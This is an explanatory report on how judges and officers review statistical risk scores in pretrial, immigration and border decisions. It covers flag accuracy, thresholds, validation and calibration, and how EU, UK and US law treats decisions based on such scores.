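# Human Review of Predictive Risk Scores in Enforcement and Detention Decisions

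## What the systems predict and what the human is asked to do

A risk score is a number or category that estimates a person's chance of a specified event, such as a new arrest or a missed court hearing. It comes from a statistical model or a points table. Courts, police forces, border agencies and immigration authorities use risk scores when they decide whom to release, supervise, search or detain. Agencies usually present the score as advice. A judge or officer makes the decision, and no consequential action should follow from the score before then. This arrangement is commonly called a human in the loop.

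The best-studied use is in decisions about release before trial in the United States. After an arrest, a judge often takes only minutes to set the conditions on which the person may leave jail. Many courts give the judge the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that estimates the person's chances of missing a hearing, being arrested again, or being arrested for violence while the case is pending. Kentucky, Arizona, New Jersey and Utah used it statewide by 2019, according to a Stanford Law School factsheet (2019).

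Immigration agencies want to know who will abscond. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used its Risk Classification Assessment since the early 2010s to recommend detention or release, and *Punishing with impunity*, a legal study of the tool, found that it recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people over time. A separate ICE model, the Hurricane Score, covered people already under supervision in the community. According to the US Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), an analyst or officer entered details of the case, the model returned a score from 1 to 5, and the officer could consider it when deciding whether to tighten or loosen supervision. The department has since listed the model as retired, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

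US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System compares travellers' data with watchlists and with rules drawn from earlier cases. A traveller who matches a rule may get a closer inspection. Until 2019 the Chicago Police Department kept a Strategic Subject List, which gave people with arrest records a score from 0 to 500 for their chance of being involved in a shooting, as the shooter or the victim. Because the score covered both, a high one could mean that a person needed protection or that they posed a threat.

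Some enforcement software predicts things other than a person's conduct. The Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes two policing products, PredPol and HunchLab, that estimate where crime is likely to occur. Biometric Update has reported that ICE's ELITE tool attaches a confidence score to an address. That score concerns where a person lives, not whether the person is dangerous.

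### Points tables and regressions

AI in criminal justice consists mostly of conventional statistics, such as regression models, according to the US Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence and Criminal Justice* (2024). *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in courts, identified only one advanced machine-learning system in real use, the Pennsylvania parole board's random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. That count may be slightly low, because the Department of Justice also mentions PATTERN, a federal prison tool, in connection with boosted regression, a machine-learning method.

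Labels are a poor guide to how complex these models are. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calls COMPAS, a commercial tool with hundreds of inputs, a black-box machine-learning model, while Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct it that produced something close to a linear regression. The Homeland Security inventory lists the Hurricane Score under machine learning but describes it as "quasi-binomial", a term statisticians use for a close relative of logistic regression. A practical reason for the simplicity is that machine learning gains most from rich material such as images or text, while a criminal-risk tool typically has a handful of inputs, chiefly age and criminal history.

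The PSA is a useful example because its points are public. Two researchers, Marie VanNostrand and Christopher Lowenkamp, built it for the Laura and John Arnold Foundation and finished in 2013. They started with 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions, dated 2001 to 2011. They used about 750,000 of these, all involving people released at some point before trial, because nobody can observe whether a detained person would have come to court. They tested hundreds of factors, found that facts from interviews did not improve the predictions, and kept nine factors from the current case and the criminal record. The table gives the points from *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, the organisation that supports the tool's users.

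| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at current arrest | none | 22 or younger: 2 | see next row |
| Current violent offence | none | none | 2, plus 1 if aged 20 or younger |
| Pending charge at time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Prior felony conviction | as above | 1 | as above |
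| Prior violent conviction | none | one or two: 1; three or more: 2 | one or two: 1; three or more: 2 |
| Missed hearing in past two years | one: 2; two or more: 4 | one: 1; two or more: 2 | none |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | none | none |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | none | 2 | none |

The PSA's points come from logistic regression, which expresses the logarithm of the odds of an event as a weighted sum of the factors. Each weight yields an odds ratio, the number by which the factor multiplies the odds when the other factors stay the same. The developers rounded these ratios to make scoring easier. Because the PSA adds the rounded ratios instead of multiplying them, a points total ranks people but can't be read directly as a probability. The developers then got the probabilities by counting how many people at each score later missed a hearing or were arrested.

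Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction that brought no jail time, and one missed hearing last year. He gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points for the risk of missing a hearing, which converts to a score of 4 on a scale of 1 to 6. He gets 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 points for the risk of a new arrest, which converts to a score of 5 on the same scale. He gets 2 points for the risk of violence, and a "violence flag" requires 4. In the data used to develop the system, 31% of people with his missed-hearing score missed a hearing, and 48% of people with his new-arrest score were arrested again.

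Suppose the pending charge had ended in dismissal but the database had not been updated. With the entry corrected, his arrest total drops to 4 points and his score to 3. People with that score have an arrest rate of 23%, half the rate for his original score.

### From probability to decision

That example contains both a probability (48%) and a category (5 out of 6). Kentucky goes further and turns the numbers into low, moderate and high risk. Categories depend on thresholds, the scores people choose as the boundaries between them. A flag signals that someone's score has crossed a threshold.

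A recommendation differs from a risk score because it proposes an action. The PSA contains no recommendations. Each jurisdiction must write a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* calls a Release Conditions Matrix. Two counties can therefore agree that a man has a 48% chance of a new arrest and recommend different actions for him without either making a statistical mistake. They disagree about how much restriction a given risk justifies, and more data would not resolve that.

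The judge then decides, but the ruling does not always determine whether the defendant leaves jail. *Triage Score* (2026), a statistical study of the PSA, uses "release" as shorthand for a judge's ruling that the defendant need not post cash bail in this proceeding. The defendant may still stay in jail, for instance because the arrest violated the terms of release in another case. Readers of any study of "release" need to check whether the term refers to the ruling or to the defendant leaving jail.

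Albright sorts decision systems into four types by how much the algorithm contributes. With no algorithm, the judge or officer works from the file alone. With a prediction only, the person sees a score but gets no guidance on how to act on it. With a prediction and a recommendation, the person sees the score and a proposed action. Under a rule that decides, the output determines the decision and nobody exercises discretion. The Hurricane Score was a prediction only, at least officially. Eric Hysen, then the Homeland Security Department's chief AI officer, wrote in a letter that Fortune (2024) quoted that it "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance". A court that uses the PSA with a matrix gives its judges a prediction and a recommendation.

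Studies that show an algorithm outperforming judges usually compare unaided judges with a rule that makes the decision from the score, and courts rarely adopt such a rule. A court needs to know how its judges behave once they have the score, and whether a recommendation comes with it. Some reformers would accept automatic decisions for release only. The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, which drew on a coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, allowed that automatic release on a low score might be reasonable but opposed automatic detention without an individual hearing.

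### The jobs a human may have

Saying that "a human decides" does not specify the human's role. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) identify nine possible roles and complain that policymakers rarely say which they mean. Some roles, such as slowing a process down or preserving somebody's job, are not meant to improve decisions. Four roles matter most for risk scores, and different people can fill them.

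Court staff usually check the data before the judge sees anything. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid scoring by hand, so software must do the arithmetic, but a person has to decide what each record means. The organisation's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) covers many such decisions. If a jail record gives a man's age as 21, a state record gives it as 31, and he has ten years of adult arrests, the assessor should use 31. If nobody can establish whether an out-of-state charge is still open, the assessor leaves it out of the score. If the state or national database is down, the assessor should not produce a score.

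Human reviewers catch many errors but still miss many. Michigan's unemployment agency once ran a system called MIDAS that accused benefit claimants of fraud and began seizing wages and tax refunds with no human involved. Crootof and colleagues report that 93% of those findings were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. The reviewed cases may have differed from the rest, so the gap does not measure the effect of review. Even so, with 44% of reviewed findings wrong, human review was a poor safeguard.

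The judge can also add facts the model lacks. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the tool predicts from recorded characteristics, X, while the judge predicts from X, from case-specific facts U that no database holds, and from noise ε, such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Human review improves a prediction when U adds more accuracy than ε removes. Under the scoring manual, for example, an assessor who leaves an unclear but serious out-of-state charge out of the score may still report it to the court. The judge has to know what the score already includes. A judge who sees a PSA score of 5 and then thinks worse of the defendant for his pending charge has counted the charge twice.

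Weighing purposes other than risk is a separate task, and no improvement in the model would remove it. Bail law calls for the lightest conditions that will secure attendance and public safety, while sentencing also involves retribution and deterrence. A judge can accept that a defendant has a 40% chance of missing a hearing and still release him, because jail would harm him too much or because a text message reminder might bring him in. The Brookings Institution notes that current tools estimate the likelihood of misconduct if no such support is given, and do not account for the support's effect. The release would count as an override, a decision that departs from the score or recommendation in either direction, even though the judge accepts the prediction.

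Last, someone has to bear responsibility for the decision. Crootof and colleagues consider this fair when the person has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. Without these, the person becomes what earlier writers called a "liability sponge", who is blamed for a result he or she could not have changed, or a "moral crumple zone", who shields the system and its designers from blame. Much can depend on one officer. The US Department of Homeland Security recorded that people with a Hurricane Score had no way to appeal, which left the officer's own case review as the obvious place to catch a mistake.

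### Agreement and deference

All four jobs require the person to be able to reach a different answer from the system's. Counting how often the two agree proves very little about whether the person can. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants and a tool recommends release for 80%. If their choices were unrelated, they would still agree in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). In practice their choices are related, since both rely on the same criminal record. A judge may decide to release a first-time shoplifter and a points table may recommend the same, and both may be right, without one having influenced the other.

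Deference means following a score or recommendation because the system gave it, when the person would otherwise have decided differently. A claim of deference is therefore partly a claim about what the person would have decided without the system. Frequent disagreement does not rule it out, because a judge may override the tool in half of all cases and defer in many of the rest. Deference can also improve a decision, as when a judge drops a bad hunch in favour of an accurate score. It is a fault when it reflects automation bias, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. To show automation bias, a researcher must know both how accurate the output was and how far it moved the decision.

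To show that judges defer to a score, researchers have to change the score or recommendation while keeping the case the same. No judge can decide one case both with and without having seen the score, so researchers compare groups of similar cases, ideally in a randomised trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) analyses a trial in which a judge received the PSA in some cases and not in others. Where judge and tool disagreed, the tool's recommendation tended to be harsher, whether or not the judge had seen it. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), using preliminary data from the first randomised trial of the PSA, found that providing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This suggests that most of the agreement would have existed without the PSA, although an average near zero can also hide shifts in opposite directions.

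Errors and policy changes have let researchers study how recommendations affect decisions. Albright recounts a study of sentencing guidelines by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, in which officials sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. With other features of the case held constant, mistakenly high or low recommendations affected the actual sentences. Albright herself studied a policy change in Kentucky, where judges were already receiving risk levels when, in June 2011, the state began recommending no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Because the risk calculation did not change, she could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the risk level. Lenient decisions became more common, even after she accounted for judges who had previously ignored the risk level.

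## From a probability to a flag

Whether judges and officers should follow a flag depends on how often flags are correct, which depends only partly on the quality of the model. With the same model, an agency can change the share of correct flags severalfold by moving its threshold or screening a different population.

### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of people with the predicted outcome whom the system flags. Specificity is the share of people without that outcome whom the system leaves unflagged. An officer looking at a flagged name wants to know the chance that the flag is correct, which is called the positive predictive value (PPV). Calculating the PPV requires sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, which is the share of everyone screened who have the predicted outcome.

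PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top of the fraction gives the correct flags and the bottom gives all flags.

Suppose a border agency screens 100,000 travellers and has good reason to stop 100 of them. Its system has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, invented figures that are generous to the system. It flags 80 of the 100 targets, but it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,900 travellers, or 999 people. Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or 7.4%, are correct. Raising sensitivity to 100% would increase that share only to 9.1%, because the 999 false flags would remain. With sensitivity at 80%, specificity would have to reach about 99.92% for half the flags to be correct. Below that level, a flag is mostly a reason to look for other evidence.

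In a hypothetical court with 1,000 defendants, 200 would miss a hearing or reoffend if released. The court's tool is much worse than the border agency's, with a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 75%. It flags 100 of those 200 defendants and 200 of the other 800, so 33% of its flags are right. The court's flags are right more than four times as often as the agency's because the predicted event is 200 times as common.

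A flag can be wrong in this sense even when the model's estimate is sound. If the tool gives a group of defendants a 33% chance of getting into trouble and a third of them do, the estimate was sound, but two thirds of the group still did nothing wrong. Among the court's 700 unflagged defendants, 100 also get into trouble, which is one in seven. The flag therefore separates people with a one-in-three chance from people with a one-in-seven chance, a smaller difference than the label "high risk" suggests.

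Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, shows little of this. The Partnership on AI warns that a model can be highly accurate about a rare event and useless for finding it. The border system correctly classifies 98.98% of travellers, but a system that flagged nobody would correctly classify 99.9%.

The same result appears in real data from PATTERN, the risk tool used in US federal prisons. Prisoners in its higher-risk grouping can earn up to 10 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days of programmes, while many in the lower grouping can earn 15. The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people for three years after their release in fiscal year 2019. The table counts people in the higher grouping as flagged.

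| Group and outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any rearrest or return to custody | 47% | 70% | 71% | 68% |
| Women, any rearrest or return to custody | 31% | 36% | 89% | 61% |
| Men, violent rearrest | 19% | 78% | 62% | 32% |
| Women, violent rearrest | 5.5% | 24% | 93% | 18% |

Flags for violence among men are right less than half as often as flags for any rearrest. This is mainly because violence has a lower base rate, rather than because the violence tool is worse. If the base rate were 47%, the tool's flags would be right 64% of the time with the same sensitivity and specificity.

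### Setting the threshold

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases from two New Mexico judicial districts. It reports how many people received each missed-hearing score and what share of them came to court. These figures are enough to calculate what would happen at each threshold a court could choose.

| Flag everyone who scores | Flags | Right | Wrong | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
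|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 710 | 366 | 344 | 14% | 96% | 52% |
| 5 or more | 1,714 | 868 | 846 | 33% | 90% | 51% |
| 4 or more | 2,914 | 1,308 | 1,606 | 49% | 80% | 45% |
| 3 or more | 4,927 | 1,856 | 3,071 | 70% | 63% | 38% |
| 2 or more | 7,996 | 2,371 | 5,625 | 89% | 32% | 30% |

Each lower threshold in the table correctly flags more people who will miss a hearing and wrongly flags more people who won't. Moving the threshold from 4 to 3 adds about 550 correct flags and 1,465 wrong ones, so a court that makes this change accepts 2.7 wrong flags for each extra right one.

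Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. If a wrong flag does harm C, and failing to flag someone who then misses court does harm B, then flagging a person with probability *p* of missing court is worthwhile when *p* × B is greater than (1 − *p*) × C, which means when *p* is above C ÷ (B + C). Someone who thinks the two errors are equally bad should therefore flag people above 50%, and the threshold falls to 25% for someone who thinks a missed hearing is three times as bad as a wrong flag. B and C are value judgements, which is why Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical.

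C also depends on the action that follows a flag. A wrong flag does the defendant almost no harm if it leads to a text message reminder, but he may lose his job if it leads to three weeks in jail. A court that uses the same threshold for both is probably using the wrong threshold for at least one of them.

Officials have changed thresholds without changing the model. In April 2022 the US attorney general changed the cut-off scores that PATTERN's general tools use to assign men and women to risk categories. The National Institute of Justice reports that adjusting these cut-offs reduced the tool's racial impact.

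The calculation with B and C also assumes that acting on the flag prevents the event, which a risk score cannot show. *Triage Score* points out that two defendants can have the same high score even though cash bail would stop one from reoffending and make no difference to the other. For some people bail could even make matters worse, but a threshold on the score treats all of these people the same way.

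### What validation studies find

To judge a model independently of any threshold, researchers usually report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later missed a hearing had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

*Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Newer figures for the PSA are similar, except for violence. In New Mexico, Severson and colleagues found AUCs of 0.713 for missed hearings, 0.678 for new arrests and 0.584 for violence. An earlier study of 22,387 felony cases in the state's Bernalillo County, Severson and Ferguson's *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo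 County's Public Safety Assessment*, found AUCs of 0.58 to 0.69. PATTERN's AUCs are higher, at 0.745 to 0.776 for assessments made shortly before release, but it uses prison records that a bail court doesn't have.

The labels for these AUC values vary more than the values themselves. Desmarais and colleagues describe the pretrial tools' validity as typically "good to excellent", and the benchmarks used in New Mexico put anything above 0.71 in that class. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), a report by the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security on algorithms in the probation service, uses a scale on which 0.6 to 0.7 is "limited" and 0.7 to 0.8 is only "reasonable". Reporting the number is safer than relying on a label. An AUC of 0.70 means that, ignoring ties, when a person who stayed out of trouble is paired with one who did not, the first has the higher score in three pairs out of ten.

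Predictions of violence deserve separate treatment because they are the most likely to keep someone in jail. *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* reports that the tools predict new crime, including violent crime, with good accuracy. The New Mexico results are hard to reconcile with that, at least for the PSA's violence flag. Of the 1,388 people flagged, 12.7% (about 176) had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7% (about 446) of the 9,484 people not flagged. Flagged people therefore had nearly three times the risk of everyone else, but the flag was wrong for about seven in eight of them and missed 72% of the people later accused of violence. In Bernalillo County, it performed poorly for Black defendants in particular.

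### The same score in a different place

A tool is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that of 100 people given a 20% risk, about 20 have the predicted outcome. The AUC can't test calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

In the data used to build the tool, the 21-year-old shoplifter's PSA scores of 4 for a missed hearing and 5 for a new arrest corresponded to risks of 31% and 48%. In the New Mexico felony cases, 37% of people with the same missed-hearing score missed a hearing, and 34% of people with the same new-arrest score had a new arrest or charge. A judge there who relied on the original figures would overestimate the risk of a new arrest and underestimate the risk of a missed hearing. Within the New Mexico study, the AUC for missed hearings was almost identical in the two districts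 (0.704 and 0.700), although 35% of defendants missed a hearing in one district and 21% in the other. Yet Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration.

A risk tool can become less accurate when it is used in another country. Dutch probation officers use OxRec, which estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years from 13 characteristics. Its developers built it using data on people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Its AUC fell from 0.75 in Sweden to 0.68 in the Netherlands. It also overestimated risk there, so the developers lowered everybody's result in the same way and kept the Swedish weights. The definitions of 11 of the 13 inputs had also changed. In the original data, a person counted as working if he had at least four paid hours a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and looking after children.

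The probation service's software also had programming errors. From 2018 it applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison, and the other way round, and it gave drug problems too little weight. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* estimates that all these faults together put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low. That figure comes from a simulation over the possible combinations of inputs, not a count of actual clients. The errors lasted seven years in a tool that officers used in every report to the courts.

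### Outcomes that nobody observes

Measuring calibration or error rates requires knowing what people did after release, which is impossible for defendants who stayed in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

If a judge detains 100 people, 60 of whom would have come to court and broken no law, her records will show 100 detentions and no failures. If she releases another 100 and police arrest 20 of them, each of those 20 mistakes can be identified, with a police report and perhaps a victim. Nothing identifies the 60 mistaken detentions. A court that learns only from the errors it can see will therefore keep finding reasons to lower the threshold for detention and none to raise it.

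The gap also affects validation studies. Severson and colleagues say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout their case. If judges detain the most worrying defendants at each score, the people left in the data will look safer than everyone with that score. The study also lists only 83% of its sample as released, which doesn't fit the exclusion. If the figures include people who never left jail, the failure rates would look too low. Courts also ordered supervision in 39% of the cases, and some of those defendants may have come to court because they were supervised.

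A partial remedy is available where courts assign cases to judges at random. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues used random assignment to study bail decisions. Lenient judges release some of the kinds of people whom strict judges detain, so the behaviour of those released can be used to estimate how similar detained defendants would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges would detain, the researchers could only try out different assumptions about that behaviour.

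At a border, by contrast, the hidden errors are mostly missed targets. Officers discover false flags when they inspect flagged travellers, but they let most others through without inspection. To check the 80% sensitivity in the border example, an agency would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged travellers.

### Arrests and offences

Even for people who are free, the data usually record arrests rather than crimes. The Partnership on AI cites US survey figures showing that victims did not report 52% of violent crimes to the police from 2006 to 2010. It also notes that police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than they arrest white Americans, although the two groups use the drug at similar rates.

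ProPublica journalists found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk label from COMPAS (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*). Critics answered that this comparison misleads when the groups have different base rates. The arithmetic partly supports the critics. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have rearrest rates of 40% and 20%. In each group, a tool flags half of the people who are later rearrested, and half of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags 200 of the 600 people who are not rearrested in the 40% group, or 33%, and 100 of the 800 in the 20% group, or 12.5%. The flags are equally reliable in both groups, but people who are not rearrested are more than twice as likely to be flagged if they belong to the 40% group.

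Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object to the base rates themselves, because reliable figures exist for who gets arrested but not for who commits crimes. Suppose both groups offend equally often, but police catch offenders in one group twice as often as in the other. The records would again show 40% and 20%, and the tool would pass a calibration test because it predicts arrests correctly. Only evidence gathered independently of the police, such as surveys of victims, could reveal the problem.

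PATTERN has a related fault that does show up in arrest data. At the same general score, Black, Hispanic and Asian people are less likely to reoffend than white people, so the tool overstates their risk relative to white people's. According to the National Institute of Justice, the prison service has been working since 2023 on an outcome measure that counts reconvictions instead of rearrests, which might reduce the gap.

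Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in studies of missed hearings, which depend less on how many police officers a district has. But the Partnership on AI observes that records of missed hearings don't distinguish people who fled from people who had a family emergency or no transport, and a judge deciding on detention should care about the difference.

### What a reviewer needs beside the score

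A reviewer can learn very little from a score of 5 out of 6, or the words "high risk", without the base rate, the error rates at the threshold in use, and a description of the people on whom researchers tested the tool. A short note could provide this information for the New Mexico violence flag. About 6 in 100 felony defendants in two districts had a new violent arrest or charge before their case ended, compared with 13 in 100 of those with the flag. Of every 100 defendants who had a new violent arrest or charge, 72 had no flag. The researchers could not check the flag's accuracy by race because 65% of the records did not include race.

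The Partnership on AI would add error bands to risk scores. In New Mexico, 50.0% of people with a missed-hearing score of 5 came to court, as did 48.5% of those with a 6. The margins of error overlap almost completely, so a judge there has no good reason to treat a 6 as worse than a 5. These margins apply to the average for everyone with a given score, so the judge cannot use them to determine how far a particular defendant differs from that average.

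A reviewer should also know which facts the tool ignores. Dutch probation officers could not enter a severe mental illness into OxRec, and the software scored every client as if he had none, so its estimate was too low for clients who had one. An officer who knows this can address the illness separately in the advice to the court.

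## When a score legally counts as the decision

Many legal limits on automated decisions apply only if a machine makes the decision. An agency can try to avoid them by placing an officer between the score and the outcome, so the limits' effect depends on how much the officer must do. The test in the European Union and the United Kingdom is whether a person was genuinely involved, while for US federal agencies it is how much weight the output carried.

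### The EU test and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Detention and refusal of entry have such effects. A solely automated decision of this kind is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights.

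Police and prosecutors mostly work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016. Its Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. The only exception is for decisions authorised by legislation that at least lets the person obtain human intervention. The person's consent is not enough to permit such a decision. Visa and asylum offices usually fall under the GDPR instead.

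In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities say that human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. If "solely" were read literally, an officer could avoid both rules by clicking "approve" on every result.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The credit agency SCHUFA had given a lender negative information about a loan applicant in Germany, and the lender refused the loan. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

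The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from either company. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA would not have made a decision. The German court that referred the case had also observed that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

The same reasoning could apply to a central police unit that scores travellers and sends the results to border posts. If guards turn away nearly everyone with a high score, the unit may have made the decision. SCHUFA concerned credit scoring under the GDPR, but the directive also uses the phrase "based solely on automated processing". The argument is weaker when one agency calculates the score and acts on it, because the traveller then has a single body to question.

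The court set no percentage for drawing "strongly" on a score, and national courts have to judge it on the facts. Frequent agreement with the score does not by itself prove that guards defer to it, so a court would learn more by checking whether they also followed scores that were wrong. It also matters whether the guard had other evidence, such as an interview with the traveller and a search of the luggage, or had seen only the score.

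### Meaningful involvement in the UK

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the relevant provisions have been in force since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. If an officer adds little to a risk score, the decision could therefore count as solely automated even without the SCHUFA judgment, which UK courts may take into account but don't have to follow.

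The Act does not define "meaningful". The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had already said in its AI guidance that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider all the available input data along with other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of review meaningful or not meaningful. A future government could use that power to raise the standard or to approve a fairly superficial review.

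An agency that fails the test now faces fewer restrictions than it used to. The old law banned significant automated decisions with a few exceptions, whereas the new one generally allows them with safeguards but keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The agency must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

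An extra exemption lets the police act on an automated decision without those safeguards if the safeguards would, for example, obstruct an investigation or endanger public security. The police must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be after an arrest.

### "A principal basis" in US federal agencies

*Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, classes a federal agency's AI as "high-impact" when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on interests such as civil liberties, privacy or safety. The agency must then follow minimum practices, obtain a waiver or stop using the AI. Because the wording is "a principal basis" rather than "the principal basis", an output can qualify even when the decision also rests on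 other evidence.

OMB states that a use of AI can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight". Under a footnote to the same passage, however, an agency can use AI within a sensitive process without the high-impact label if the output does not actually serve as a principal basis for the decision.

A presumption against the agency applies to some uses, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement, tracking people's locations, decisions about bail and pretrial detention, and risk assessments of foreign nationals for immigration or detention. To rebut it, an official must send a written determination to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must normally publish a summary with its reasons.

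The presumption is weaker than it looks because the list itself covers AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is what an agency would want to deny. The Biden administration's memo, which this one replaced, applied the presumption to AI used to "control or significantly influence" outcomes in the listed areas, and an agency would find influence much harder to deny.

The definition of AI leaves another gap. OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but says no system is too simple to count as AI. A regression with five inputs is therefore covered, while a points table whose weights officials chose by hand may not be, even if the two produce nearly identical scores.

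The most detailed official reading of "principal basis" comes from federal hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) is a memo to agencies from the director of the US Office of Personnel Management, written in consultation with OMB. It does not bind immigration officers, and OMB's memo takes precedence where the two conflict. Kupor treats the question as "functional, not formal", so the answer depends on what supplied the justification for the decision. An AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official reads the underlying documents, would reach the same result from them alone and gives reasons that cite them. If officials ratify outputs without examining the documents, the output is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure.

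Kupor also covers scores. An official should be able to trace each score to the adopted scoring plan and the applicant's own answers. Otherwise, the score is likely to be a principal basis for the decision, even if a human certifies it.

That standard fits risk scores less well. A hiring plan defines what the employer will give credit for, so an official who confirms that an applicant earned 80 points has confirmed the basis for the applicant's rank. A risk table estimates how likely a future event is. An officer can confirm that a man's record earns him 7 points without gaining any independent reason to think the man will be arrested again. A traceable score makes errors in the record easier to find, but the officer still relies on the table for the prediction.

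| Rule | When it applies | Effect of human review | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision is based solely on automated processing; a score can be that decision if the recipient draws strongly on it | Genuine review takes the decision outside the rule | Unlawful unless a contract, consent or legislation permits it |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | A decision with adverse legal or significant effects is based solely on automated processing | Same as for the GDPR | Unlawful unless legislation permits it with safeguards |
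| UK Act of 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Meaningful involvement takes the decision outside the rule | Generally lawful with safeguards; tighter limits for sensitive data |
| OMB memo | AI output is a principal basis for a significant decision or action | Not enough by itself | Minimum practices, a waiver or an end to the use |

Suppose an officer spends ten minutes on each file and sometimes rejects the score, but relies on it heavily in close cases. The EU and UK rules on automated decisions would probably not apply, while the US memo could. Although the US test is broader on paper, a US agency classifies its own systems, whereas EU and UK regulators and courts can overrule an agency that misjudges its own review. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) says it is unclear whether anyone can challenge a US agency's classification.

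The EU's AI Act takes another route, attaching oversight duties to categories of high-risk system, including many that only assist a human decision.

### The Homeland Security inventory in 2026

The US Department of Homeland Security published its 2025 inventory of AI uses on 28 January 2026. Hendrix's *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (2026) counts 238 entries, of which the department classed 55 as high-impact, 134 as not high-impact and 49 as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) gives lower figures of 51, 108 and 46 because it counts only active uses.

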